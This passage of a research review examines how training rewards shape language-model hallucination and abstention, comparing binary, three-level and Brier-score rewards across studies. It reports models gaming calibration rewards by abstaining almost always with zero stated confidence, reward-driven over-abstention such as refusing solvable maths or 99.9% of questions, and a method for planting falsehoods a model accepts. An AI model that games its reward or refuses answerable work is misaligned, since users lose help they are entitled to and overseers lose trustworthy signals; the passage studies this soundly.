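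The absolute fabrication rates are uncertain. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone hand-labeled the citations used to check it. Against those labels, the full procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations in a sample of 150. Partway through the run, the model also began marking more citations as fabricated, though there was no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others. The originally registered procedure gave a smaller difference of 33.5 points on the 12 checkpoints, because it accepted citations that an earlier automatic check had wrongly marked as real. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to account for the whole difference between base and post-trained models.

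### Why the prompt cannot identify the reward

A model might invent sources simply because it does what it is asked. Naboulsi considers this rival explanation and cannot rule it out. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model asked for two citations it cannot check will sometimes supply false ones, even if training never rewarded deceptive-looking scholarship. The prompt that asked for a longer answer rules out length as the main cause, but not instruction-following.

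The same difficulty affects the open-rubric experiment. Grok 4 gives fewer wrong answers under a stated penalty, so its usual willingness to answer did not depend only on what it knew. The experiment doesn't show whether that willingness came from a binary correctness reward, from demonstrations that always ended in an answer, or from confident text in pretraining, because a prompt could reduce guessing in all three cases.

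Failure to follow the instructions is also ambiguous. If a model keeps guessing when told not to, the habit may be strong, its confidence may be inaccurate, or it may be bad at turning "75% credit" into a decision. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric can still hallucinate in an ordinary conversation, where it falls back on its default behavior.

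The citation study follows the same model families through training, which gives one clue about where a default comes from. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference tuning, and they stayed at 17 in the final releases. Those two stages train a model to imitate demonstrations and to produce the kind of response preferred in comparisons. In the Tülu 3 models, only the last stage rewarded correct answers, and in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests it barely changed abstention either. We can therefore learn little about binary correctness rewards from the invented citations, since most of the increase came before those rewards were in use.

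## Does changing the training reward bring abstention back?

Researchers can test more directly how guessing became a model's default by training copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards. Prompt experiments can't show this. The usual comparison is between a binary correctness reward and a three-level reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The three-level reward favors answering only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, the same threshold as on a test with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

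### One model, two rewards

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *TruthRL* and *KARL* all ran this comparison. All three used GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, and started from chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The CRAG results come from *TruthRL*, and the results for Natural Questions without documents come from *KARL*. The results for Natural Questions with documents, where the prompt included passages from a search, are calculated from the scores published in *CalibraRL*.

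| Questions and starting model | Before training | Binary reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG with documents, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8, 43.5, 7.7 | 60.3, 39.5, 0.2 | 56.6, 19.4, 24.0 |
| CRAG without documents, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1, 44.5, 15.4 | 42.8, 57.2, 0.0 | 38.7, 16.3, 45.0 |
| Natural Questions without documents, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7, 55.3, 6.0 | 56.3, 43.7, 0.0 | 34.9, 11.5, 53.6 |
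| Natural Questions without documents, Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0, 44.5, 32.5 | 37.0, 63.0, 0.0 | 11.9, 5.1, 83.0 |
| Natural Questions with documents, Llama 3 8B | 27.5, 36.6, 36.0 | 49.5, 50.5, 0.1 | 33.7, 19.4, 46.9 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in every case. The three-level reward led to 51% to 92% fewer wrong answers than the binary one. The two trained models in each row had the same starting point and training questions, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the difference.

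How much hallucination a binary reward adds depends partly on how often the model abstained before training. Llama had rarely abstained on Natural Questions without documents, and its error share fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it learned to answer more questions correctly. Qwen had abstained on almost a third of the same questions, and its error share rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

The loss of right answers that came with the extra caution also varied widely. On CRAG without documents, the model trained with the three-level reward had a wrong-answer rate 41 points lower than the model trained with the binary reward, and a right-answer rate only 4 points lower. For Llama on Natural Questions without documents, the wrong-answer rate was 32 points lower, but the right-answer rate was also 21 points lower.

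*KARL* trained its models on factual questions without a chain of thought and limited each response to 64 tokens, so they were not reasoning models in the usual sense. The results show how a reward affects abstention, but not how strong the effect is in a model that has already had long reasoning training.

### How much should "I don't know" earn?

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

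They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The last two columns again give correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance above which answering pays | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8, 48.6, 6.6 | 65.4, 27.3, 7.3 |
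| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0.0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0, 0.0, 100.0 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

The models responded much as the arithmetic predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the abstention reward is −0.5, and neither model abstained. When the reward is 0.3, a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above 65%. Granite, which was right less than half the time overall, stopped answering entirely, while Qwen, which was right about two thirds of the time, kept answering most questions.

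Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. Their figures for Qwen don't support this well. Compared with the untrained model given the same fifth option, training with an abstention reward of 0 left wrong answers almost unchanged and lowered right answers by about 10 points. A reward of 0.3 lowered both by 17 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The study also has no run in which an abstention scored the same as a wrong answer.

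*TruthRL* made a similar comparison on CRAG with documents, and the effect was gentler. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% as the reward for abstaining increased from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right one lost, but raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed fewer wrong answers than right ones.

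### How training can overshoot

Group normalisation explains how a three-level reward can push a model too far towards abstaining. Suppose seven of eight samples are wrong and the eighth is an abstention. The rewards are −1 seven times and 0 once, so the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is √(7/8 × 1/8), or 0.331. The abstention's advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.38.

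If the abstention earned −0.99 instead of 0, the mean would be −0.99875 and the standard deviation 0.00331, so the advantage would still be 2.65. When a group has only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them, so any abstention reward above the score for a wrong answer gives the same advantage. The value the developer chooses matters only in groups that also contain a right answer, as the table shows.

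| Right | Wrong | Abstaining | Advantage of abstaining at −0.5 | At 0 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.59 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

This may be why the size of the reward mattered so much on MedMCQA, where even a group of blind guesses usually includes at least one right answer. Groups without a right answer are much more common on open questions, where the size of the reward has less influence.

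A group of sampled responses with no right answer has no effect on training under a binary correctness reward, but it gives abstention its largest push under a three-level reward. *KARL* sampled Llama and Qwen on two question sets and found that, among the groups that could affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common.

Many of those groups come from questions that the model could learn to answer. If a model is right 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. If it abstains on half of the eight samples, the four remaining attempts will all fail 66% of the time. More abstention therefore makes groups without a right answer more common, and training on those groups increases abstention further. If all eight samples abstain, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

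*KARL* calls this the abstention trap. When the model was updated after every 64 questions, the three-level reward quickly led Llama to abstain on every question. Larger batches reduced the damage, though accuracy still dropped early in training. Yet the same model had room to improve, since the binary reward raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%.

A strict grader can have a similar effect. When *TruthRL* replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule, Llama abstained on 96.4% of the CRAG questions and got none right. Such a rule probably rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, so some groups that contain a right answer seem to contain none.

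The KARL method uses an adaptive reward that is meant to avoid the trap. An abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any sample in the group is right, and 1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a binary one. In the second stage, all of them use the adaptive reward. After training, Llama answered 42.7% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 40.6%.

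The adaptive reward alone doesn't keep the model from learning to abstain too much. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, it gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65, the same as the fixed reward does. When the researchers used it on every question from the start, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, close to its results with the fixed reward. Most of the benefit seems to come from the half of the first stage that uses the binary reward, where groups without a right answer have no effect and the model has time to improve.

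Whether the fixed reward produced too much abstention depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a one-point penalty per error, KARL's net score for Llama on Natural Questions is 26.0, compared with 23.4 for the fixed reward. For Qwen, the fixed reward scores higher, 6.8 to 2.1, even though the model declined 83% of the questions. KARL looks better on the paper's own reliability score, which gives more weight to answering.

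### Paying for honest confidence

Abstaining forces a model to make a yes-or-no decision. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer and state how confident it was. If q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have long used. It is small when the model is confident and right or doubtful and wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

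(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting its real chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27.

A model might also try to avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. That would earn 0, which is less than the 0.09 that an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns on average. In general, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it fails for some other scoring rules. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the same honest answer would earn about −0.31 on average,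 so the deliberately wrong answer would do better.

The researchers took Qwen2.5 7B before any chat training and trained it to reason on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. The control model had the same training but with a binary reward. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the last three columns show averages over six other tests in general knowledge, science and mathematics.

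| Model | HotpotQA: correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tests: correct | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The binary-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the probability that this model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. The model therefore had some information about which of its answers were right, but had not learned to report it. The comparison somewhat favours the Brier score, because the binary-trained model had not been trained to state its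 confidence.

Unlike a binary reward, this one also gives a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. The reward is then −q², so training favours the less confident of the wrong answers. There is no abstention trap, because no response can replace an answer with "I don't know."

This training does not reduce wrong answers by itself. Both trained models still answer, and about 37% of the HotpotQA answers were wrong with a binary reward and 38% with the Brier score. To reduce them, someone has to choose a confidence level below which the system withholds its answer. At an AUROC of 0.69, this would remove more wrong answers than right ones, but it would still remove a fair number of right ones.

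### When there is nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes produces. In one version of the *KARL* experiment, Llama was trained with a binary reward for the whole first stage and stopped abstaining. The second stage offered a full point for abstaining whenever no answer in the group was right, but this did not bring abstention back because Llama never produced an abstention to reward. It finished with 55.5% right, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions.

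Jha and colleagues ran into the same problem with competition mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. The share of wrong answers fell from 54%, but only because the model got better at mathematics.

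The training questions matter as well, because a reward for abstaining on failed questions has little effect if the model seldom fails. When *KARL* trained Llama only on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. After training on questions it got right about 10% of the time, Llama abstained on 38.6% and got 18.4% wrong.

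Changing the reward can therefore be enough on its own if the model still abstains occasionally and training includes enough questions it can't answer. Otherwise, training has to change in other ways too.

### Demonstrations, success rates and evidence

One remedy is to train the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. They report that this halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which is true relative to the original model. Relative to the model trained by reward alone, the demonstrations reduced wrong answers by 8 points and right answers by 31.

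Demonstrations can also do harm when the model already abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried their method with and without first fine-tuning the models to say "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge. With this fine-tuning, Llama's average error share over three question sets was 25% instead of 14%, and its net score was 16.9 instead of 21.8. Qwen also did worse. Demonstrations seem useful mainly for starting a behaviour the model lacks.

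Another remedy is to test which questions the model can answer and reward it for abstaining on the rest. *TruthRL* sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown if all of them were wrong. Abstaining on an unknown question then earned a full point. Adding these labels to the binary reward cut wrong answers on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6%, but adding them to the three-level reward raised wrong answers from 19.4% to 21.9%. *TruthRL* suggests that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

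Basing the reward for abstaining on up-to-date measurements helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues use the other answers in each group to recalculate this reward, making it higher when most attempts fail. Replacing the recalculated reward with a fixed reward of 0 raised the average error share from 14.2% to 16.1% for Llama and from 19.2% to 20.2% for Qwen. GRPO already compares an abstention with the other answers to the same question, so training with a fixed reward still uses much of this information.

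Retrieved documents can supply information that the model lacks. Under the three-level reward on CRAG, supplying documents raised Llama's right answers from 38.7% to 56.6% and cut abstentions from 45.0% to 24.0%. Wrong answers rose slightly, from 16.3% to 19.4%. The documents turned abstentions into right answers, while the reward was mainly responsible for preventing wrong ones.

### A reasoning model that started abstaining

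Documents can also help score answers during training, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Its results are the most relevant to reasoning models because the training started from two finished ones, Qwen3 8B and 4B. The researchers took questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected web pages relevant to each. A larger model then compared every response with the pages. A response earned 0 if it contradicted them anywhere and 1 otherwise, whereas Li and Ng's reward scores each sentence separately.

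Under this scheme, "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so a model could get the full reward by never answering. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which tended to answer. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The table shows how training changed the 8B model's results on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompts allowed "I don't know" before and after training. The percentages for correct answers, and for abstentions before training, are calculated from the paper's other figures.

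| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8% → 55.2% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1% → 27.5% |

Few of the abstentions on PopQA were unnecessary. When the researchers told the trained model to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 18% when it could abstain. So it would have been right on only about one in twenty of the questions it abstained on. On GPQA, the figure was about one in six, below the one in four expected from random guessing. The original model scored about the same as the trained one when both had to guess, so training had not erased facts.

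The average score on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. The smaller model improved less on the two question sets. Its wrong answers fell from 82.2% to 46.6% on PopQA and from 55.1% to 37.3% on GPQA.

More reinforcement learning on the same conversations did not by itself produce this change. When the reward was another model's assessment of overall response quality, Qwen3 8B still got 68.8% of the PopQA questions wrong. The study did not include a run with a binary correctness reward, so it does not show that such a reward had made Qwen3 guess in the first place. But it shows that a model can have enough self-knowledge after reasoning training to abstain selectively once the reward favors abstaining.

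### Is trained abstention only a surface pattern?

A model could learn to write "I don't know" after certain kinds of question without using any signal of what it knows. *KARL* makes this criticism of supervised fine-tuning, which it argues teaches models to memorise patterns of refusal. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue more broadly that a transformer can use the phrase only in contexts like those it was trained on.

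Tests on unfamiliar questions can check the criticism. If a model refuses at random, its accuracy on the questions it still answers should stay the same. If it refuses because of a superficial feature of the training questions, it should refuse the wrong questions in an unfamiliar set. The next table compares a fixed three-level reward with supervised demonstrations from R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has failed. BioASQ covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. Each cell lists correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

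| Trained on, then tested on | Before training | Demonstrations | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, Natural Questions | 43.9, 49.2, 6.9 | 25.9, 42.5, 31.6 | 43.8, 30.9, 25.3 |
| CRAG, GSM8K | 83.0, 16.3, 0.7 | 2.4, 6.4, 91.3 | 84.6, 12.7, 2.7 |
| Natural Questions, BioASQ | 55.8, 43.9, 0.3 | 27.9, 6.5, 65.6 | 39.0, 4.0, 57.0 |
| Natural Questions, ARC-Challenge | 81.7, 18.0, 0.3 | 10.3, 1.9, 87.8 | 71.9, 10.0, 18.1 |

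The criticism applies to much of the training with demonstrations. After learning to decline factual questions, a model refused 91.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, most of which it could have solved. On ARC-Challenge, 84% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 82% before training, so its refusals were little better than random. The demonstrations led to clearly selective refusals only on BioASQ.

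Training by reward transferred much better. The model trained on CRAG cut its wrong answers on Natural Questions by 18 points and lost almost no right ones. It rarely declined mathematics problems. On BioASQ, 91% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 56% before training. These results suggest that its abstention was not just a habit tied to the wording of the training questions.

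However, the training that produced selective refusal also reduced right answers by 17 points on BioASQ and 10 on ARC-Challenge. Llama also lost 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, where it declined to answer 28.1% of the questions. With KARL's two-stage training, the model gained 2 points on BioASQ and lost 2 on each of the other two benchmarks, so much of this loss is avoidable.

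Transfer also depended on the questions used in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, it had a positive net score on the other question sets. A model trained on TriviaQA scored −1.4 on HotpotQA, slightly worse than never answering. TriviaQA is the easiest of the three, so the model may have gotten too few questions wrong during training to learn when to abstain.

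Reward training that follows demonstrations does not always teach a model to abstain on the problems it would get wrong. Granite had solved 46% of the mathematics problems before training. Jha and colleagues trained it first on demonstrations based on its own mistakes and then with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Afterward it declined 81.2% of the problems and got 46% of the rest right, the accuracy expected if it had declined at random.

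Almost all of these tests use short questions with a prompt that allows "I don't know," so they don't show whether the behaviour would persist in ordinary conversation. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports encouraging results on this point. When asked for biographies, the trained Qwen3 8B made 13.6 factual claims on average instead of 30.0, and the claims it left out were mostly false, since the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

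Larger models benefited too, though they had fewer errors to remove. On CRAG with documents, *TruthRL*'s three-level reward cut the share of wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 26.4% to 17.3% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's share of right answers fell from 58.5% to 57.9%.

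## Which experiments could tell the causes apart?

Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found no study in which one specified change, with everything else matched, both improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable about facts. Of these sources, 34 came from their collection of 312 papers and company reports, and 24 came from outside it.

### The matched test

The test compares a model that has undergone the change with a control that has not. ΔR is the difference in reasoning ability and ΔF the difference in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The change has a joint adverse effect if

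ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain in reasoning and the smallest loss in factual reliability that would matter. Researchers have to choose them before seeing the results. A gain or loss counts only if even the low end of its uncertainty range reaches the margin. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and a new training method raises a reasoning score by 6 ± 2 points and lowers factual reliability by 4 ± 3 points. The gain counts because it is at least 4 points, but the loss doesn't because it could be as small as 1 point.

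In a training experiment, both models must start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the change being tested. If the experiment changes how the model is used, such as by giving it a longer thinking budget, the weights must be the same. Either way, the test questions and graders must match.

There were still no positive cases after dropping the margins and the statistical requirements, so the main obstacle is the design of the studies. For example, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of reasoning tokens, which does not measure reasoning ability.

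A study that passed would still not identify the cause, since any of the four candidate causes could make a better reasoner less reliable. Yu and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for several mechanisms separately. They rate "rewards favor answering" as a supported synthesis, meaning that compatible findings point the same way, but they describe the reward experiments behind it as bounded. In their view, no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one checkpoint, keep the data, budget, optimization and evaluation the same, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Naboulsi likewise concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove that rewards cause invented citations.

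### What each cause predicts

Each row of the table assumes that one cause produces most of the errors. Each column changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Main cause | Reward gives credit for abstaining | Model learns the missing facts | Confidence signal improves | Reasoning gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading incentives | Wrong answers become abstentions, and few right answers are lost | Fewer errors, but the model still guesses at whatever it doesn't know | Little change while guessing still pays | Errors change mainly because the model attempts more or fewer questions |
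| Knowledge gap | Wrong answers become abstentions, not right answers | Wrong answers become right ones | No new right answers | Little help with facts the weights don't hold |
| Poor self-knowledge | Right answers disappear along with wrong ones | Fewer errors, but the rest are as hard to detect as before | Fewer errors at the same coverage | Helps only if reasoning makes confidence more informative |
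| Error accumulation | Most errors on known facts remain | Errors remain on multi-step questions about known facts | The model catches more of its slips | More errors on questions it gets right when it answers directly |

The predictions for incentives and knowledge gaps are almost the same in the rewards column, because a model guesses wrong only when it lacks a fact and answers anyway. An experiment that changes only the reward can therefore separate incentives from poor self-knowledge and from error accumulation, but separating incentives from knowledge gaps requires controlling what the model knows.

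### Several rewards, one checkpoint

The best starting point would be a model that has learned to write long reasoning from demonstrations but has had no reinforcement learning yet. It must still abstain sometimes, or there would be no abstentions for a binary reward to suppress. Researchers would train copies of it with a binary correctness reward, a three-level reward and a few variants. Every copy would be trained on the same questions, generate the same number of sampled answers and be evaluated on the same test.

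The experiments would also repeat each run with several random seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that decide whether to act or abstain, warns in an appendix that comparing rewards using single runs can mislead, because reinforcement learning is partly random.

It would be strong evidence against the incentive account if the difference in abstention rate between the copies trained with binary and three-level rewards was no larger than the difference between seeds. If the three-level reward removed the same proportion of right and wrong answers, the reward would control how often the model abstains, but poor self-knowledge would keep the model from abstaining on the questions it would get wrong.

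*TruthRL* and *KARL* have already compared different rewards by training from the same checkpoint, though they started with chat models. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried more reward levels. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 or 0 for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly every question. Raising that reward to −0.9 sharply reduced the share they answered, and raising it further made little consistent difference.

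This is good evidence that the reward causes the change, but it doesn't fit the idea that the model weighs expected scores like a test-taker. When abstaining scores −0.9, answering has the higher expected score if the chance of being right is above 5%, whereas when abstaining scores 0, that chance must be above 50%. A model that followed these thresholds would have answered many more questions at −0.9 than at 0. Group normalisation explains the jump better, because in a group with no right answers, any abstention reward above the score for an error gives an abstention the same advantage, however large the reward is.

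Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning model, Qwen3 8B with thinking switched on, was also insensitive to the abstention reward. After training with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it answered 50.1%, 50.5% and 46.4% of the test questions from Natural Questions, respectively. Differences this small could be noise between runs.

Other reward formulas have much larger effects on abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with several rewards for stating confidence accurately. The model abstained on 3% of the problems before training. Afterwards it abstained on 99.9% with one formula, 98.8% with another and 0.6% with a third. Even on easy problems, the first two formulas made it abstain at least 97% of the time. A reward that scored only the stated confidence could produce this,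 because a model that never answers and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the questions.

The experiment therefore has to report right answers, wrong answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

The test also has to check that an abstention expresses uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) looked at models that chose "Unknown" on questions with enough information to decide between true and false. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by no more than 6.2 points. Some abstentions apparently reflect a tendency to pick the extra option rather than caution, so each version of the test needs a copy with a meaningless option.

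Even a perfect comparison of training rewards would test only whether grading incentives cause hallucination through training. Ravikumar distinguishes the training reward from selection among finished models, and argues that leaderboard reform affects training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

### Training on invented facts

With ordinary questions, researchers have to use a model's answers to estimate which facts it has learned, and repeated failure on a question does not prove that the model hasn't learned the answer. If researchers invent the facts, they know which ones appeared in the model's training data and how often.

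*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) shows how to set this up. The researchers continued a model's pretraining on some invented facts so that it would know them, and withheld others so that they stayed unknown. The model also learned a reserved group of facts that never appeared in later training. Testing it on this group shows whether later training has made it worse at answering questions about facts it had already learned.

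To test the effect of incentives, researchers could show a model invented facts about people, with each fact appearing 0, 1, 10 or 100 times, and then train copies of the model with different rewards. They could count how often each copy attempts known and unknown questions. The formula for W uses these rates, which would otherwise have to be guessed.

An experiment could also vary how easy the fact is to guess. At least one of eight blind guesses at a birth month is right about 50% of the time, compared with 2% for a full birthday. If models learn to guess because a binary reward reinforces lucky guesses, training on unknown birth months should suppress abstention much more than training on unknown birthdays. A knowledge gap alone would not produce this difference, because the model is equally ignorant in both cases.

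Researchers could also separate familiarity from knowledge by training the model on twenty facts about one person, but not her birthplace, and on nothing about another person. Only one of the names would be familiar, but the training data would contain neither birthplace. Naboulsi's comparison of obscure and non-existent works could not separate familiarity from knowledge.

If copies of a model trained with different rewards guessed equally often at facts they had never seen, that would count against the incentive account. So would finding that, whatever the reward, most errors were confident answers about facts the model had seen only once or a few times. This second finding would point to half-learned facts and poor self-knowledge.

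Miao and Kearns controlled how often invented biographies appeared but did not vary a reward. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a more detailed account of how models learn such facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each worded in ten different sentences. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was correct.

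The models learned to recognise right answers before they could produce them. With too little training data, they recognised answers well above chance but produced almost none. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal this stage. Testing whether a model knows an answer therefore requires both a recall test and a recognition test.

Further training on unrelated facts caused recall to collapse, while recognition declined more gradually. If reasoning training does the same, lost recall could make a model give more false answers, even though it would still have much of the information it needs to reject them when asked to check. Measuring recall and recognition before and after reinforcement learning would show whether this happens.

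Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, models gave the new answer but still judged the old one correct. An experiment could use this method to plant falsehoods that a model accepts. A penalty for errors should do little to stop the model from repeating the falsehoods it holds confidently, so they would give a baseline for the errors that incentives can't explain.

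Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored differently from facts learned in pretraining, so the results might not carry over exactly to real birthdays.

### Changing one step in a chain

To find out whether a false step does harm, researchers have to put it there themselves.

Suppose a model is asked which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Its chain of thought gives the year as 1973 and then names *The Dark Side of the Moon*. The researchers cut the chain off after the date and make four copies. They leave the first unchanged, reword the date in the second, change it to 1975 in the third, and add a false but irrelevant statement to the fourth. The model then continues each copy 32 times. In the 1975 copy, the model has reused the false date if it answers *Wish You Were Here*, which came out that year, and has repaired the error if it still answers *The Dark Side of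 the Moon*. The reworded copy shows how much any edit disturbs the answer, and the copy with the irrelevant statement shows whether false statements do harm even when the answer doesn't depend on them.

Inserting a false step shows how much it lowers accuracy, but not how often models write one themselves. If 30% of chains on known questions naturally contained such a step, and inserting one lowered accuracy by 20 points, false steps would lower overall accuracy on those questions by about 6 points. The incentive account would explain little if false steps led to most wrong answers and copies of a model trained with different rewards made and reused them equally often.

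Researchers could use the same method to test guesses at unknown facts, by inserting a tentative false guess, such as "maybe in 2005", into a chain that ends in an abstention. If the model then answers instead of abstaining, the guess has made it more willing to answer. If this happens more often in a copy trained with a binary reward, incentives and error accumulation are acting together.

Several groups have built parts of this experiment. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a language model write a plausible but wrong next step in a mathematics problem, or paraphrase the reasoning so far. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts unhelpful thoughts and compares performance with and without them. But a model may detect that such text is unlike its own. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated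 Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) avoids this by using each model's own failed attempts at 131 mathematics questions. It cuts each attempt off at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and has the model continue 32 times from each point.

A wrong final answer can have many causes, so the best evidence that a model reused a false step is a final answer that changes in the way that step implies. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds pairs of reasoning chains that match up to a chosen step, where one chain makes an error and then continues from it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaces the model's activations at one step with those from a run in which that step named something else. It counts the step as mattering only if the final answer becomes the one the altered step implies. It also makes the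 same replacement at a random place in the chain as a control.

In this last study, the prompt supplies the facts, and two of the other studies use mathematics. The experiment still needs questions that require the model to recall facts.

### Was the signal lost, or only its use?

Researchers could test whether reasoning training destroys a model's internal information about whether its answers are right, or only stops the model from using it. They would train a probe on the original model's activations to predict whether each answer is right, and have the model abstain when the prediction falls below a threshold. After reasoning training, they would apply the old probe to the new model and also train a new probe on it. They would then compare all three setups at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered.

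| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
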